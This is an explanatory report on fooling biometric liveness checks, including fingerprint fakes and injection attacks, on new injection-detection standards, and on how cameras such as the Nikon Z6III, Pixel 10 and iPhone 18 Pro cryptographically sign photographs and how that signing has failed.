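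The 2025 edition of LivDet, a fingerprint contest that has run since 2009, tested this problem more directly. The organisers supplied no training data, so that teams could not tune their detectors to the test. *LivDet2025* (Orrù, Micheletto and colleagues, 2026) compares fakes copied from a cooperating person's finger with fakes made from traces left on a surface. The table shows the share of each kind that the three entries missed in one of the contest's challenges. The shares are given as ranges because the organisers used two scanners.

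| Entry | Fakes from a cooperating finger | Fakes from left-behind traces |
|---|---|---|
| Dermalog | 1–3% | 40–58% |
| JIIOV | 7% | 46–49% |
| UNIFESP | 8–15% | 13–28% |

Orrù and colleagues conclude that detecting unknown attacks remains an open problem. But their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of novelty. Two of the teams had trained on data from the 2021 contest, which already included fakes of the second kind, so these may simply be harder to detect. The contest's other track, in which phones photographed fingers without contact, gives a clearer result. Its only entry classified at least 95% of samples correctly on three phone models that were represented in its training data. On a fourth, unfamiliar model, its accuracy fell to 56% because the change of camera led it to reject 93% of the real fingers as fakes.

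Laboratory tests have trouble measuring this weakness because testers can only present the fakes they have. In *Brief comments on 63B-4*, a submission to NIST, Bringer (2024) argued that test-based evaluations miss the vulnerabilities of leading products, and preferred security evaluations, in which experts search for a way in. Passing a fixed test is still useful evidence about common attacks, but it doesn't rule out weaknesses that a determined attacker might find.

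### From the camera to the data behind it

The photographs, masks and artificial fingers in these tests all had to be presented to a sensor. An injection attack bypasses the sensor. In Biometric Update's *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard*, Kévin Carta, who directs the testing company CLR Labs, explained that good liveness checks easily detect a fake face on a screen, which encourages attackers to bypass the camera. Video that never appeared on a screen has no screen texture, reflections or tablet edge for the check to find.

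*Virtual camera detection* (2025) describes two ways to attack remote face checks using a virtual camera, a program that other software treats as a physical camera. In one, the attacker supplies a synthetic video of the victim. In the other, a real camera films the attacker while software replaces the attacker's face with the victim's in real time. The second method weakens prompts to turn or blink as a defence, because a live person can follow them.

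A bank can't easily rule this out, because the applicant controls the device, just as film buyers controlled their players. Ngan and colleagues note that on personal devices a virtual camera is hard to tell from a physical one, and that in some settings nobody can guarantee the sensor's integrity. Attackers who inject false data into a camera's signing path exploit a similar weakness.

Injection is also easier to repeat than a physical fake. Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* reports a warning from experts at the European Association for Biometrics, an industry and research body, that attackers who can inject false data into a system can do so at volume. The experts add that border gates resist physical fakes well but may become more exposed to injection as they send more data over networks.

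Liveness checks still make injection harder. According to NIST's guidelines, the attacker has to get the false video into the channel and also make it good enough to pass the check, but this isn't enough to stop every such attack. The guidelines therefore call for evidence about the device as well as the face.

### New standards for injection

The ISO/IEC 30107 series identifies nine points where someone could attack a biometric system, but it covers testing for only the first, the presentation of a fake to the sensor. Europe's standards body, CEN, addressed part of this gap in November 2024 with a technical specification, CEN/TS 18099. iTeh Standards' *Biometric data injection attack detection* contains part of the specification.

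The specification separates the method of injection, meaning how the data get in, from the instrument, meaning the false image or video. A defence may address either, for example by detecting a virtual camera or signs of a face swap in the video. Evaluators also rate how difficult a successful attack was, based on the time, expertise, equipment and knowledge of the product it required. This is closer to the search for weaknesses that Bringer wanted than to a count of rejected fakes. The specification does not cover the testing of cryptographic components such as secure chips. CEN approved it provisionally, for three years.

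ISO's *Biometric data injection attack detection* lists an international version, ISO/IEC 25456, as a working draft whose scope repeats the European text almost word for word. Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026) gives 2027 as the planned publication date. iBeta, a testing laboratory, already offers evaluations against the European specification. ISO's *Biometric deepfake attack detection* describes a companion project that would standardise tests of software that detects generated or altered media.

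The US guidelines of July 2025 require organisations that verify identities remotely to use technical controls to gain confidence that a genuine sensor produced the media, for example by detecting virtual cameras or phones with their built-in restrictions removed. These organisations must also analyse everything an applicant submits for signs of forgery. NIST recommends, but does not require, that they authenticate the sensor or use device attestation. Experts at the European association consider attestation in camera firmware technically possible but unlikely to become mandatory soon, because many webcams and built-in cameras lack such protection.

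### How common injection is

Nobody can count the injections that succeed unnoticed, because each one looks like an ordinary customer, but police and prosecutors have documented individual cases. In 2021 Chinese prosecutors described a group that had fooled a government tax system's face check with manipulated video, fed in through a phone with a hijacked camera, and then issued false invoices worth about 500 million yuan. In 2023 Hong Kong police arrested members of a ring that had used stolen identity cards to apply for loans and bank accounts. Police found that the ring had used face-swapping software against face checks at least 20 times, but their count does not distinguish injected video from video shown to a camera.

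The US Treasury's financial crimes unit, FinCEN, warned in November 2024 that banks were filing more reports of suspected deepfakes, including altered identity documents. Some of the increase may reflect greater awareness among bank staff, and the reports cover more than injection.

Vendors publish much larger numbers. iProov, which sells liveness checks, reported that face-swap attacks rose by 704% between the first and second halves of 2023. Without a starting count, the percentage doesn't show how many attacks there were. In a joint market report, Biometric Update and the research firm Goode Intelligence forecast more than four billion injection attacks by 2028, including those that fail. The documented cases show that criminals use injection for profit, but they don't support an estimate of how often it works.

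### Defences that helped

A photograph could no longer unlock phones that had dedicated depth hardware. Depth is a more useful cue for checking a face than for checking a photograph of an arbitrary scene, because a face has a predictable shape. Apple also protected the data path from the sensor. According to its security documentation, the Face ID camera signs its images and depth maps before sending them to a secure processor, and it randomizes the order of captures to make replay harder. A bank that receives a webcam selfie over the internet has none of these protections.

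Prompts defeat a photograph and can defeat a recording if the attacker can't predict them. Android's blink test stopped neither because it always asked for the same simple movement. For remote sessions with a staff member, NIST now requires random requests, such as asking the applicant to move an object between the face and the camera. This is meant to make forgeries easier to spot, since face-swapping software has to redraw the hidden parts of the face correctly in real time. Prompts also take time, and the Homeland Security results show how many genuine users an active check can reject.

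Attempt limits work best against weak fakes. If a fake had a 7% chance of success on each independent try, the chance of at least one success would be 97% in fifty tries and 30% in five. But the worst of the direct copies in Matsumoto's study succeeded 68% of the time, and at that rate five tries are almost certain to be enough. Still, a limit is easy to impose and applies whatever the fake is made of. The FIDO Alliance is an industry group for secure logins, and the change history in its certification rules, *Biometrics Requirements* (2025), lists a rate-limit requirement from 2017.

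When a system compares a sample with an enrolled person's record, a fake must both look alive and match the record, and copying often damages the detail needed for a match. In LivDet2025's test of complete systems, JIIOV's liveness detector missed 27% of fakes, but its combined system accepted only 16%. For Dermalog, the figures were 96% and 51%. UNIFESP's combined system accepted 0.2% of fakes but was unusable because it also rejected 99.7% of genuine attempts.

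JIIOV's system accepted about 5% of fakes made with the finger owner's cooperation, which would have met NIST's 7% limit, but it accepted 26% to 30% of fakes made from fingerprints left on surfaces. Comparing a sample with a reference also offers less protection when someone opens a new account, because the only reference is then the portrait on an identity document, and an impostor who has stolen the document can base a fake on that portrait.

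Human review lets an operator keep a strict threshold without turning away everyone who fails it. For in-person checks, NIST requires staff to look at the finger or face for unnatural materials, which is a simple way to catch many artificial fingers. For remote checks, it recommends that people review automated decisions and requires training in the signs of manipulated video, such as delays and mismatched skin tone. NHIMG, an identity-security publisher, lists it as a warning sign when a system relies on reviewers to spot synthetic media. Reviewers also have limited time. In the earlier example of 100,000 applicants, they would have to examine 1,092 flagged cases to find 93 impostors, and they would never see the seven impostors the check missed.

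## How cameras sign photographs, and how that signing has failed

A bank that doubts a selfie can ask the applicant for another or pass the case to its staff, but someone who comes across a photograph online has only the file. If the file is to contain evidence that a camera took the picture, the camera has to add that evidence at the moment of capture. Engineers have worked on such cameras for more than thirty years, and the first ones on sale failed in much the same way as DVD encryption.

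### The first signing cameras

Gary Friedman, an engineer at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, described a signing camera in his 1993 paper *The Trustworthy Digital Camera*. The factory would put a unique private key in each camera's processor and mark the matching public key on the housing. When someone took a picture, the processor would hash the image file, encrypt the hash with the private key and save the result alongside the picture. Anyone who doubted the picture could use the public key to recover the original hash, compute a fresh one and compare the two. Today's cameras sign pictures in much the same way. But his design had no certificates, so a stranger needed some other way to know that a public key belonged to a real camera. It also kept no record of edits, and even a harmless crop would make the check fail.

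Canon and Nikon later sold verification systems for their professional cameras, aimed at customers such as police forces and insurers. The camera marked each picture, and the maker's software reported whether anyone had changed it since. In November 2010 ElcomSoft, a Russian security company, announced that it had recovered the secrets Canon's cameras used to mark pictures. It published doctored pictures that passed Canon's check as originals, including one of an astronaut planting a Soviet flag on the Moon. In April 2011 it announced the same result for Nikon, again with doctored pictures that Nikon's software accepted. Dmitry Sklyarov, who did the Canon work, had been arrested by the FBI in 2001 over a program that removed the copy protection from Adobe's e-books.

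ElcomSoft said it had warned Nikon and got no reply. Canon announced no fix at the time, and Sklyarov argued that cameras already on the market could not be fixed. He said future models would have to keep the secret key in a chip from which it could not be extracted, and run only the manufacturer's software.

Like the makers of DVD players, the camera makers had sold people machines with the secret key inside. Copying a film with a leaked disc key doesn't make anyone else's disc less genuine. But a leaked camera key lets people forge signatures that are indistinguishable from real ones, so the signatures on honest photographs no longer prove that they are genuine.

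### From the finished picture to the trust list

Suppose a current C2PA camera photographs the flooded bridge. Its processor first turns the sensor's readings into a picture, which on a phone can mean merging several exposures. The camera usually starts signing only after this processing.

The camera then writes its assertions, C2PA's word for labelled statements about the file. C2PA's implementation guidance requires every standard manifest to contain at least one assertion, which records whether the file is new or an existing one opened for editing. For new pictures, this assertion must also give a source type. The source type codes come from IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, and they distinguish between an ordinary digital capture, a capture merged from several frames, and the output of a generative model. Much of the credential's value for the bridge picture depends on this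 code. Other assertions may give the camera model, the time or the place. The specification also lets the signing program separate its own statements from those it only collected, such as text from another program.

Next, a hash ties these statements to one particular picture. C2PA calls this link a hard binding and recommends SHA-256, a widely used hash function. The manifest normally sits inside the photograph's file, and adding it would change a hash of the whole file, so the camera has to leave part of the file out of the hash. Designers first tried listing the parts that the hash covered, but this allowed attackers to add content that altered the picture without changing the hash. The standard now lists the parts that the hash omits instead, and anything added outside them counts as tampering. The omitted parts can still be changed, so makers have to choose them carefully.

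The camera does not sign the picture directly. It builds a claim, which refers to each assertion by its hash, and signs that. If the assertions are A₁ to Aₙ, H is the hash function and k is the camera's private key, then in simplified form:

claim = H(A₁), H(A₂), …, H(Aₙ)

signature = Sign(k, claim)

One of the assertions, A₁, contains the hash of the photograph. If a forger changes a pixel, the photograph no longer matches A₁. If the forger then rewrites A₁ to fit the new picture, A₁ no longer matches the claim. Rewriting the claim invalidates the signature, which nobody can replace without using k. The assertions, the claim and the signature together form the manifest.

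The certificate identifies the signer. According to C2PA's security guidance, the signer has been a product, such as a camera or an app, rather than its user since version 2.0 of the specification. A photographer can optionally add a statement of identity, but C2PA leaves the format to others, so how far the statement can be trusted depends on the scheme behind it.

Finally, a validator checks whether the certificate's issuer is on C2PA's trust list. Every C2PA validator has to recognise the authorities on this list, and an organisation can add others for its own use. A validator built for a fixed set of sources may accept only those sources. For instance, a rail operator could run one that recognises only its own inspectors' cameras.

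If a picture desk crops the photograph, its software makes a second manifest and signs it with its own certificate. This manifest records that the desk opened an existing file, identifies the original as the parent, and lists the edits. The camera's manifest stays in the file so that anyone can trace the photograph's history. An editor may delete some earlier assertions, such as a location that would endanger the photographer, but the new manifest must record the deletion.

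None of these steps tests whether an assertion is true. A camera's software writes "digital capture" whenever it registers a picture as taken. The reliability of that statement depends on how hard the software is to tamper with, which C2PA began grading in 2025.

### Assurance levels, and what Google had to show

The C2PA Conformance Program examines products that write credentials, software that checks them, and the authorities that issue certificates. Young and colleagues describe it as the rules behind the official trust list. It covers how certificates are issued and revoked, and publishes a register of the products that have passed. A product's assurance level indicates how well the product protects its keys and software. From version 2.3 of the specification, the signing certificate can carry this level, so a validator could distinguish a well-protected phone from a program on a laptop.

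Viewers may never see the difference. Young and colleagues found no guidance on how the level should affect what people see. One platform might display it while another hides every credential with a low level, and the researchers expect such inconsistency to confuse people.

Google's camera app for the Pixel 10 reached Level 2, the highest that C2PA had defined, in 2025. Lynch and Hanna (2025), in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*, explain what this took. Level 2 calls for evidence that is hard to forge and that starts in the hardware, so a maker's description of its own good practice isn't enough. Before Google's certificate authority issues a certificate to a phone, it checks four things:

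- The phone is a genuine physical device, with a chain of checks that runs from the moment it starts up to the operating system.
- It has started a certified version of Android. The authority also learns how recently the phone received security updates.
- The program asking for the certificate is the registered camera app, which the authority recognises from the app's name and its developer's signature.
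- The phone created the private key inside its Titan M2 security chip, which holds the top Common Criteria grade for resistance to attack.

The phone proves these points by attestation. This meets much of what Sklyarov asked of Canon, because the key is stored in a chip built to resist extraction and the authority can refuse a phone running the wrong software.

Google also wanted to avoid tying photographs to people. If a phone signed every picture with the same key, anyone could link a photograph posted anonymously to one posted under the owner's name, so each Pixel key signs only one photograph. Google can verify from the attestation that a real phone with the right app is requesting certificates, but not whose phone it is. Lynch and Hanna say the certificate authority keeps no record of internet addresses, which could be used to identify the owner.

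Certificates expire, so a credential also needs a trusted timestamp to show that the photograph was signed before the expiry date. Cameras usually get one from an online service. The Pixel can issue its own, using a clock separate from the one the user can set. It synchronises this clock when online and can keep using it offline as long as the phone stays switched on.

The four checks cover the phone, its software and its key, but not the path pixels take from the sensor to the app. Lynch and Hanna say Google is working with C2PA on future levels that reach deeper into the hardware. The main weakness of the present level, which they acknowledge, is that any claim depends on the app and the operating system being intact, and that depends on both having the latest security patches. Google is candid about this risk despite its large stake in the outcome, as it makes the phone, runs the certificate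 authority and sits on C2PA's steering committee.

### Which devices sign in December 2026

Camera makers first offered signing to news agencies. Sony worked with the Associated Press, Canon with Reuters and Nikon with Agence France-Presse, according to heise's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication*. The article raises the concern that such separate partnerships would undermine a common standard. Signing has since spread to products that anyone can buy, on very different terms.

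| Device | What it signs | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Google Pixel 10 phones | Every JPEG from Google's camera app | Built in |
| Leica M11-P | Photographs | Built in, no subscription |
| Sony Alpha and FX cameras, at least ten models | JPEG and raw stills | Paid licence for individual photographers |
| Canon EOS R1 and R5 Mark II | Photographs | Added by a firmware update in 2025 |
| Nikon Z6III | Photographs, until September 2025 | Suspended, with no confirmed return |
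| Samsung phones from the Galaxy S25 | At launch in 2025, pictures made or altered with AI tools | Built in |
| Apple iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max | Pictures taken in a special mode with the main camera | Built in, but uses Apple's own system |

Sony's service, the newest on offer, had served large news organisations since 2023 and opened to individuals in December 2026. Brecher's *Sony-Kameras können jetzt Echtheit von Fotos verifizieren* puts the camera licence at €24.99 a month. Photographers can then send clients a link to a report on a picture, with one report a month free and 30 for a further €6.99. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* says that the camera signs each picture at the moment of capture and that the service does not cover video.

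At that price, signing will appeal mainly to people who sell photographs and need to prove where they came from. Google instead wants people in general to sort pictures into those with proof of how they were made and those without. Lynch and Hanna cite research that found that when only AI-generated pictures are labeled, people wrongly assume that all the others are real. Google's approach works only if ordinary photographs routinely carry the proof, which is presumably why the Pixel signs all of them. A credential on a Samsung phone's picture may mean almost the reverse of one on a Pixel's, because Samsung began by attaching credentials to pictures that AI had changed. Viewers therefore have to read a credential's contents, since they learn little from its presence alone.

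California will soon push makers towards Google's approach. AB 853, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, extends the state's AI Transparency Act to companies that make cameras, phones and voice recorders. It applies to devices first produced for sale in the state from 1 January 2028. A maker must offer users a "latent disclosure", meaning information in the file that people do not see when they look at the picture. The disclosure must convey the maker's name, the device's name and version, and the date and time. The maker must also set the device to embed these disclosures by default. Both duties apply only as far as they are technically feasible and fit widely adopted specifications from an established standards body.

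The law does not name C2PA or set an assurance level. Cameras already write their make, model and the time into unsigned EXIF metadata that anyone can edit, and the law's wording for device makers appears to leave open whether this would satisfy it. If makers adopt C2PA, nearly every new phone on sale in California could be signing photographs within a few years, including cheap models with little hardware protection. Young and colleagues warn that misleading credentials from poorly protected devices could damage the reputation of well-protected ones, and they advise lawmakers to raise their demands only as fast as the technology improves.

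### The Nikon Z6III, August and September 2025

Nikon's return to signing was short. On 27 August 2025, Nikon released firmware that made the Z6III, a mirrorless camera for enthusiasts and professionals, its first product to support C2PA (Nikon, 2025). Owners applied for a certificate through Nikon Imaging Cloud, the company's online service, and loaded it onto the camera. Nikon said owners could then prove that a photo had been taken with a Nikon camera.

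Within days, a photographer, Adam Horshack, got a Z6III to sign a picture taken by a second camera that had no certificate. One of the Z6III's functions accepted an existing image file without checking where it came from, and the camera then signed the result as its own photograph. Horshack did not need to break the cryptography, as heise points out.

Nikon says it confirmed the fault on 4 September, eight days after the launch, and it suspended the service soon afterwards. Horshack meanwhile got the camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* makes clear that this was an exact digital copy of the generated picture, not a photograph of a screen. The credential still marked the picture as a capture, although no lens or sensor had played any part in making it.

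Later in September, Nikon notified the photographers who had signed up that it was invalidating every certificate it had issued between the launch and the suspension, and that the credentials on their pictures no longer counted as proof of provenance. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* calls this a setback for a company that had presented the feature as a key step against misinformation.

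The suspension alone would not have been enough. It stopped Nikon from issuing new certificates, but a Z6III that already had one could keep signing until its owner next connected it to Imaging Cloud, which then removed the certificate. Someone who wanted to misuse the camera had every reason not to connect it. Revocation works without the owner's cooperation, but only if validators check for it, and at the time the common ones did not by default.

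Horshack thought Nikon had done everything it could, and the speed of its response supports his view. Nikon withdrew the certificates within a month of confirming the fault, far faster than the Blu-ray licensing authority could block a leaked key. It could do so partly because the service was new and only a few weeks of photographs were at stake. After several years, withdrawing them would have removed the proof of authenticity from many genuine photographs.

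Those early users lost their credentials through no fault of their own. The same camera had signed a genuine photograph of a heron and the flying pug in the same way, so nothing in the signatures distinguished them, and Nikon withdrew all the credentials.

Nikon promised to announce the service's return once it had solved the problem. Horshack hoped a firmware update would fix the fault and let Nikon issue new certificates, but heise reported that Nikon had given no timetable. No return has been confirmed since.

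The fault seems to be a mistake about what counts as taking a photograph. Nikon had considered part of this problem, since according to its launch notice the camera does not add provenance data to pictures edited in the camera. That rule did not stop the function Horshack used. C2PA's format can accurately describe an image built from several others, because the manifest can list each one as an ingredient, along with any provenance it has. For the pug, an accurate entry would have shown a component of unknown origin. Alternatively, Nikon could have prevented the camera from signing anything that included a file it had not made. Either solution would have required Nikon's engineers to check every route by which image data can reach the signing step, and a modern camera has many features that handle image files.

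ElcomSoft's attacks and Horshack's therefore require different fixes. After 2010, the obvious fix was to protect the signing key better, but even perfect key protection would not have stopped Horshack's attack on the Z6III, which worked without extracting the key.

### Why a protected key can sign a false picture

Young and colleagues reached a general version of this conclusion in their January 2026 study for Microsoft. They call a result "high confidence" when a validator can establish, under stated conditions, that a file is unchanged and that the signer's statements about it are the original ones. A valid C2PA manifest meets that test. But they add that the statements may be inaccurate, and that their reliability varies greatly with the kind of device that made them. They therefore exclude conventional offline cameras from high-confidence results unless the maker builds in a secure enclave,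 a protected part of a chip that runs its own code and that the rest of the device cannot access.

A camera belongs to its user, who may be the person who wants a false credential. When an online AI service generates and signs an image in a data centre, by contrast, the operators want the signing to work properly and customers never touch the machines.

Two parts of a solution for such devices already exist. Secure storage prevents anyone from copying the signing key out of the device. A protected program gathers the assertions, builds the manifest and signs it out of reach of other software, so an attacker cannot rewrite the assertions before the program signs them.

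They do not secure the input. The protected program has to receive a picture from somewhere, along with a request to sign it. If an attacker controls the picture's route or the application making the request, the program can work correctly and still sign a false picture. The hash will match, the signature will be valid and the key will never have left its chip.

Young and colleagues consider this problem especially hard on an ordinary computer, where the owner can modify almost anything. To secure signing, software makers would have to redesign most applications and move parts of them into enclaves. They might also need protected channels from cameras and microphones, a fixed list of programs allowed to request a signature, and a ban on user-supplied statements. These changes would remove much of what people like about a general-purpose computer.

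Phones have an advantage because their makers never gave owners that much power and because attestation can show that the signing program is running unaltered. A dedicated camera may have stronger or weaker protection, depending on the model. Young and colleagues distinguish simple point-and-shoot cameras from the high-end ones that news organisations buy, which may include secure chips.

Lynch and Hanna call the problem "relatively tractable" on phones, meaning easier than on PCs. In August 2026 a researcher showed that compromised Android phones could put valid camera credentials on images they had never taken. This doesn't contradict Lynch and Hanna's 2025 claims, which all assumed an intact app and operating system, but viewers who see a credential can't inspect the phone to check that assumption. Most people will never tamper with their phones, and a credential is still useful evidence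 for their photographs. It is much weaker evidence when the photographer has a motive to deceive and some technical skill, or can get help from someone who has it.

Young and colleagues still want secure signing on local devices to become widely available, because people who document abuses or disasters often work where the internet is slow, cut off or unsafe to use, and may need proof of provenance more than anyone. They recommend certificates that state how secure the device is, and validators that show results from weaker devices in a way that discourages viewers from relying on them too heavily. They propose research with users to work out what that display should look like.

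Microsoft sells cloud computing, so its preference for signing in data centres deserves some caution. Still, the Z6III had already supported the argument about local devices. The comparison between cloud and local signing is less helpful for photography, because a cloud service can certify the origin of a generated image that it made itself, but for a photograph it has to rely on what the device reports. Moving the signing key to a data centre would protect the key without showing that the picture came from a lens. Showing that requires protection that begins at the sensor, as it does in Apple's design.

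## Signing pixels inside the image sensor

Protecting the signing key doesn't help if the pixels are false before they are signed, which can happen at more than one place in an ordinary camera. The sensor sends its readings over a short internal link to an image processor, and software then builds the viewable picture. *Signing Right Away* (Jang, 2025) reports that the usual form of this link neither encrypts nor authenticates the data, so the processor accepts whatever arrives. Jang calls a valid signature on false data "garbage in, gospel out". An attacker who controls a phone's operating system can also change the picture while software is processing it.

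### Protected links and signing chips

Jang's remedy starts by making the sensor and the phone's main chip prove their identities to each other. After that, the sensor attaches a message authentication code to each frame, which is a short tag computed from the data and a secret that the two parts share. If s is the secret and Rᵢ the raw pixels of frame number i, then in simplified form:

tagᵢ = MAC(s, i, Rᵢ)

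If someone changes a pixel on the way, the tag no longer matches. The frame number exposes an old frame that someone sends again.

Only the main chip can rely on the tag. Because that chip also knows s, it could have made the tag itself, so the tag proves nothing to a viewer. Jang therefore wants a protected area of the chip to check the tags, process the picture and sign a C2PA manifest. Any C2PA validator could read the result, but viewers would have to trust all the image-processing software inside the protected area.

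An industry standard, the MIPI Alliance's Camera Security Framework, already covers the link. The alliance, which sets standards for connections inside devices, developed the framework mainly for cars, where a driver-assistance computer has to verify that its cameras' data are genuine. The framework doesn't give anyone outside the device proof that the data are genuine, and Jang's proposal is meant to add that step. Jang did some prototyping, but the proposal is mainly an architecture and a plan for building it.

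*On-Device Watermarking* (Kherraz, 2025) proposes signing earlier. Light builds up electrical charge in a sensor, and a converter turns the charge into numbers. Kherraz would put a signing chip directly after the converter or, as a more practical alternative, build the function into the image processor. This is only a proposal. To get manufacturers to adopt it, Kherraz would follow the example of Blu-ray, whose licence obliged player makers to include copy protection. Blu-ray shows that an industry can impose a common hardware scheme, but its leaked keys make it a less reassuring precedent for security.

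Kherraz also points out that if a camera has its own key, people can link its pictures. Sharing a key among many cameras makes it harder to tell which owner took a picture, but one hacked camera then discredits the pictures from all of them. Kherraz prefers to give each chip a set of keys from which it picks at random. This only partly prevents linking, because if a photographer publishes fifty pictures from a chip with ten keys, about five will share each key and can still be linked.

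Starling Lab, a research group with a base at Stanford, has gone further towards a working camera. Its *Authenticated Camera Capture* describes special firmware for Canon cameras that hashes the image and its metadata, signs the hash with a key from a security chip and writes the result into the JPEG. This keeps the key safer than Canon's old system did. But the camera signs only the finished picture, so an attacker could still alter or replace the image data between the sensor and the signing step.

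### How Apple makes a reference image

Apple Reference Image, which went on sale with the iPhone 18 Pro on 18 September 2026, moves signing into the sensor. Gregory, whom Apple briefed before the launch, explains that each sensor generates its own key pair when it first starts up on the production line, and never releases the private key. Apple certifies the public key. The factory records which sensor belongs with which Secure Enclave, the phone's separate security processor.

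When the photographer selects Reference mode, the sensor restarts in a restricted state. It signs the raw pixels immediately after capture, and Apple says the sensor's own firmware cannot modify them. The sensor does no demosaicing, tone adjustment or compression. The pixels are already signed when they reach the operating system, and any later change would invalidate the signature.

Some of a photograph's metadata, such as focal length, exposure and digital zoom, comes from outside the sensor. The Secure Enclave signs these values, which Apple says cannot alter the pixels.

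The sensor's signature also covers the time token from before the capture, and the phone adds the later one. The phone's connection determines how narrowly the two tokens date a photograph. Suppose a phone receives a token at 9:50, photographs the flooded bridge at 10:02 and gets its next token at 10:03. The reference image then places the capture within thirteen minutes. If the flood has knocked out the mobile network and the phone reconnects only at 18:30, the window grows to eight hours and forty minutes, which would still expose a reference image from last winter. When Apple cannot verify the earlier token, it substitutes 31 March 2026, because the feature did not exist before that date, and the window may be many months wide.

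The phone saves the pixels, metadata and tokens together as what Apple calls a secure digital negative. The photographer can keep this file indefinitely, pass it on undeveloped, or send it to Private Cloud Compute, a server system that Apple designed so that nobody, including Apple, can see the data it processes. According to TechSpot's *Apple details how the iPhone 18 Pro can cryptographically prove a photo* (2026), the servers check both signatures and confirm that the sensor and Secure Enclave belong to the same iPhone and that the software handling the image is approved. They also score how closely the data resemble the output of Apple's camera hardware, then develop the negative into a JPEG.

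Apple's signing service signs the JPEG, and the same Apple signature appears on every reference image. The signature combines two algorithms, RSA-3072 and ML-DSA-87, so a forger would have to break both. Cryptographers designed ML-DSA to withstand quantum computers, which matters for photographs that people may want to check decades from now.

The Photos app shows the reference image beside the ordinary photo. If the photographer has erased a person from the ordinary photo, that person still appears in the reference image. Kherraz had suggested a similar comparison, because even a minor edit invalidates a signature made at the sensor and viewers need an easy way to see the original.

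Few people can make reference images so far. At launch, Apple (2026) limited the feature to the main camera of the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max, which start at $1,199, and users have to switch it on. Apple did not offer it in China, citing regulatory requirements. In the EU, people could develop and view reference images but not take them, and Apple gave no reason.

### Fidelity to the sensor

Apple's three requirements for a high-assurance system are semantic authenticity, resilience to compromise and privacy preservation. The formal requirement for semantic authenticity is that a reference image must faithfully show what the sensor captured. Elsewhere, Apple writes that users should be able to trust that the image "corresponds to the scene that was actually photographed".

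The two descriptions are equivalent when someone photographs the bridge itself, but they differ when someone photographs a screen, because Apple's evidence supports only the formal requirement.

Even that requirement depends on honest development of the raw pixels. Apple says that experts can examine the software that develops them to verify that it does not alter the negative. A tamper-proof public log records each version that the servers use. Flyingpenguin's *Apple WWDC Announces Privacy Leap Off a Cliff* objects that Apple offers no reproducible build, which would let outsiders compile the published code and confirm that it matches the program on the servers. The criticism concerns Private Cloud Compute in general, but it would also matter for photographs if the same gap exists there.

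Outsiders have examined parts of the service. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) assesses its privacy by reverse-engineering the phone software that communicates with the servers. Apple (2026) has also published an auditor's examination of its controls over server setup for the year to April 2026. Both predate the launch of Reference Image, so they can't establish whether the servers develop photographs faithfully.

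Checking a disputed picture is also different from inspecting the software. An expert would want to compare the raw pixels in the negative with the JPEG. But after development, the phone moves the negative to the deleted photos and erases it 30 days later unless the photographer recovers it. Anyone who expects a photograph to end up in court would do well to keep its negative.

### Resilience to compromise

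Apple wants reference images to stay trustworthy even if an attacker tampers with the sensor, tries common cryptographic attacks or jailbreaks the phone (removes its built-in software restrictions). The design defends most convincingly against jailbreaking. The compromised Android phones of August 2026 could put valid credentials on images they had never taken. On an iPhone in Reference mode, controlling the operating system should not be enough to do this, because the operating system never holds the sensor's key.

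The attacker would then have to defeat the sensor's own hardware. As a second defence, Apple's servers use a neural network to score each negative on the physical characteristics of its raw data. According to Gregory, Apple also keeps a running score for each camera. If a series of photographs from a camera drifts too far from what Apple's sensors should physically produce, Apple can revoke every image from that camera's sensor.

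Apple keeps the workings of this model private. Gregory finds that defensible, because publishing them would help people defeat the check. The detector also stays on Apple's servers, whereas watermark detectors had to go in players that customers could take home. But because of the secrecy, outsiders can't readily tell how often the model misses a forgery or flags a genuine photograph. Outside tests provided such error rates for liveness checks.

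Gregory also points out that Apple does not say in its paper whether the fraud analysis looks for recaptured screens, although specialist capture apps have included such checks for some time. A check for genuine sensor data would not catch a recaptured screen, so Apple would need a separate test for signs of a display.

If a fraudulent image gets through, Apple can revoke that photograph or all photographs from the sensor that took it. Nikon could not be this precise with the Z6III and had to withdraw every certificate it had issued. But revoking a sensor could also invalidate an honest owner's reference images if they sold their iPhone and the buyer tampered with its sensor.

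No outside laboratory appears to have published a test of Reference Image since it went on sale. Horshack needed only days to find the fault in Nikon's camera, so eleven weeks without a public break is mildly encouraging. But nobody is known to have seriously tried to break Reference Image, and an attack on a signing sensor would probably take specialist skills and much more time than Horshack's did.

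### Privacy and accountability

For privacy, Apple requires that outsiders be unable to tell whether the same phone took two reference images, and that nobody, including Apple, see what the pictures show. The first requirement depends on the common signature, which gives photographers the anonymity of Kherraz's shared key without putting a shared key in anyone's phone. Each sensor has a unique key, but Apple's servers check the sensor's signature and then replace it with their own.

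Apple has tried to limit what it learns. The phone requests its time tokens through Oblivious HTTP, which hides the phone's internet address from the timestamp service. 9to5Mac, a news site that covers Apple, examined a test version of iOS 27 in August and reported that the system would send Apple only certain sensor information and metadata, not the raw photo.

These precautions matter most to people who document abuses. WITNESS, a human rights organisation where Gregory helped build early capture tools, has worked through seven adversarial scenarios involving provenance systems. It warns that without suitable safeguards, such systems could reveal people's identities, help others profile their behaviour and enable surveillance.

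Apple criticises C2PA-based systems for creating risks by tying an image to the public identity of a person or device. This criticism applies less to the Pixel 10, which uses each key for only one photograph. *Privacy for C2PA signers* (Paquin, 2026) describes other ways to protect signers' privacy. One is to use a pseudonymous certificate, which the current specification allows, but people who check the file then have to obtain the certificate by another route. The most private methods would require changes to the specification or extra processing of the signed file.

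Anonymity makes it harder to judge the source of a picture. Suppose a rail operator receives two reference images of the flooded bridge from different angles. They would be good corroboration if two people had taken them, but one person could have taken both with one phone, perhaps by photographing two pictures on the same screen. The signatures are designed to hide whether two images came from the same phone. The operator also can't tell whether a picture came from the phone used in last month's hoax, unless Apple has already revoked that sensor's images.

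A photographer can give up some of this protection voluntarily. A newspaper can ask its staff for their names, locations and negatives. Because each negative contains signatures specific to the phone, the newspaper could compare negatives to show that two pictures came from different devices. This requires knowing whom to ask, so a stranger looking at an anonymous post has only Apple's assurance.

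### Dependence on Apple

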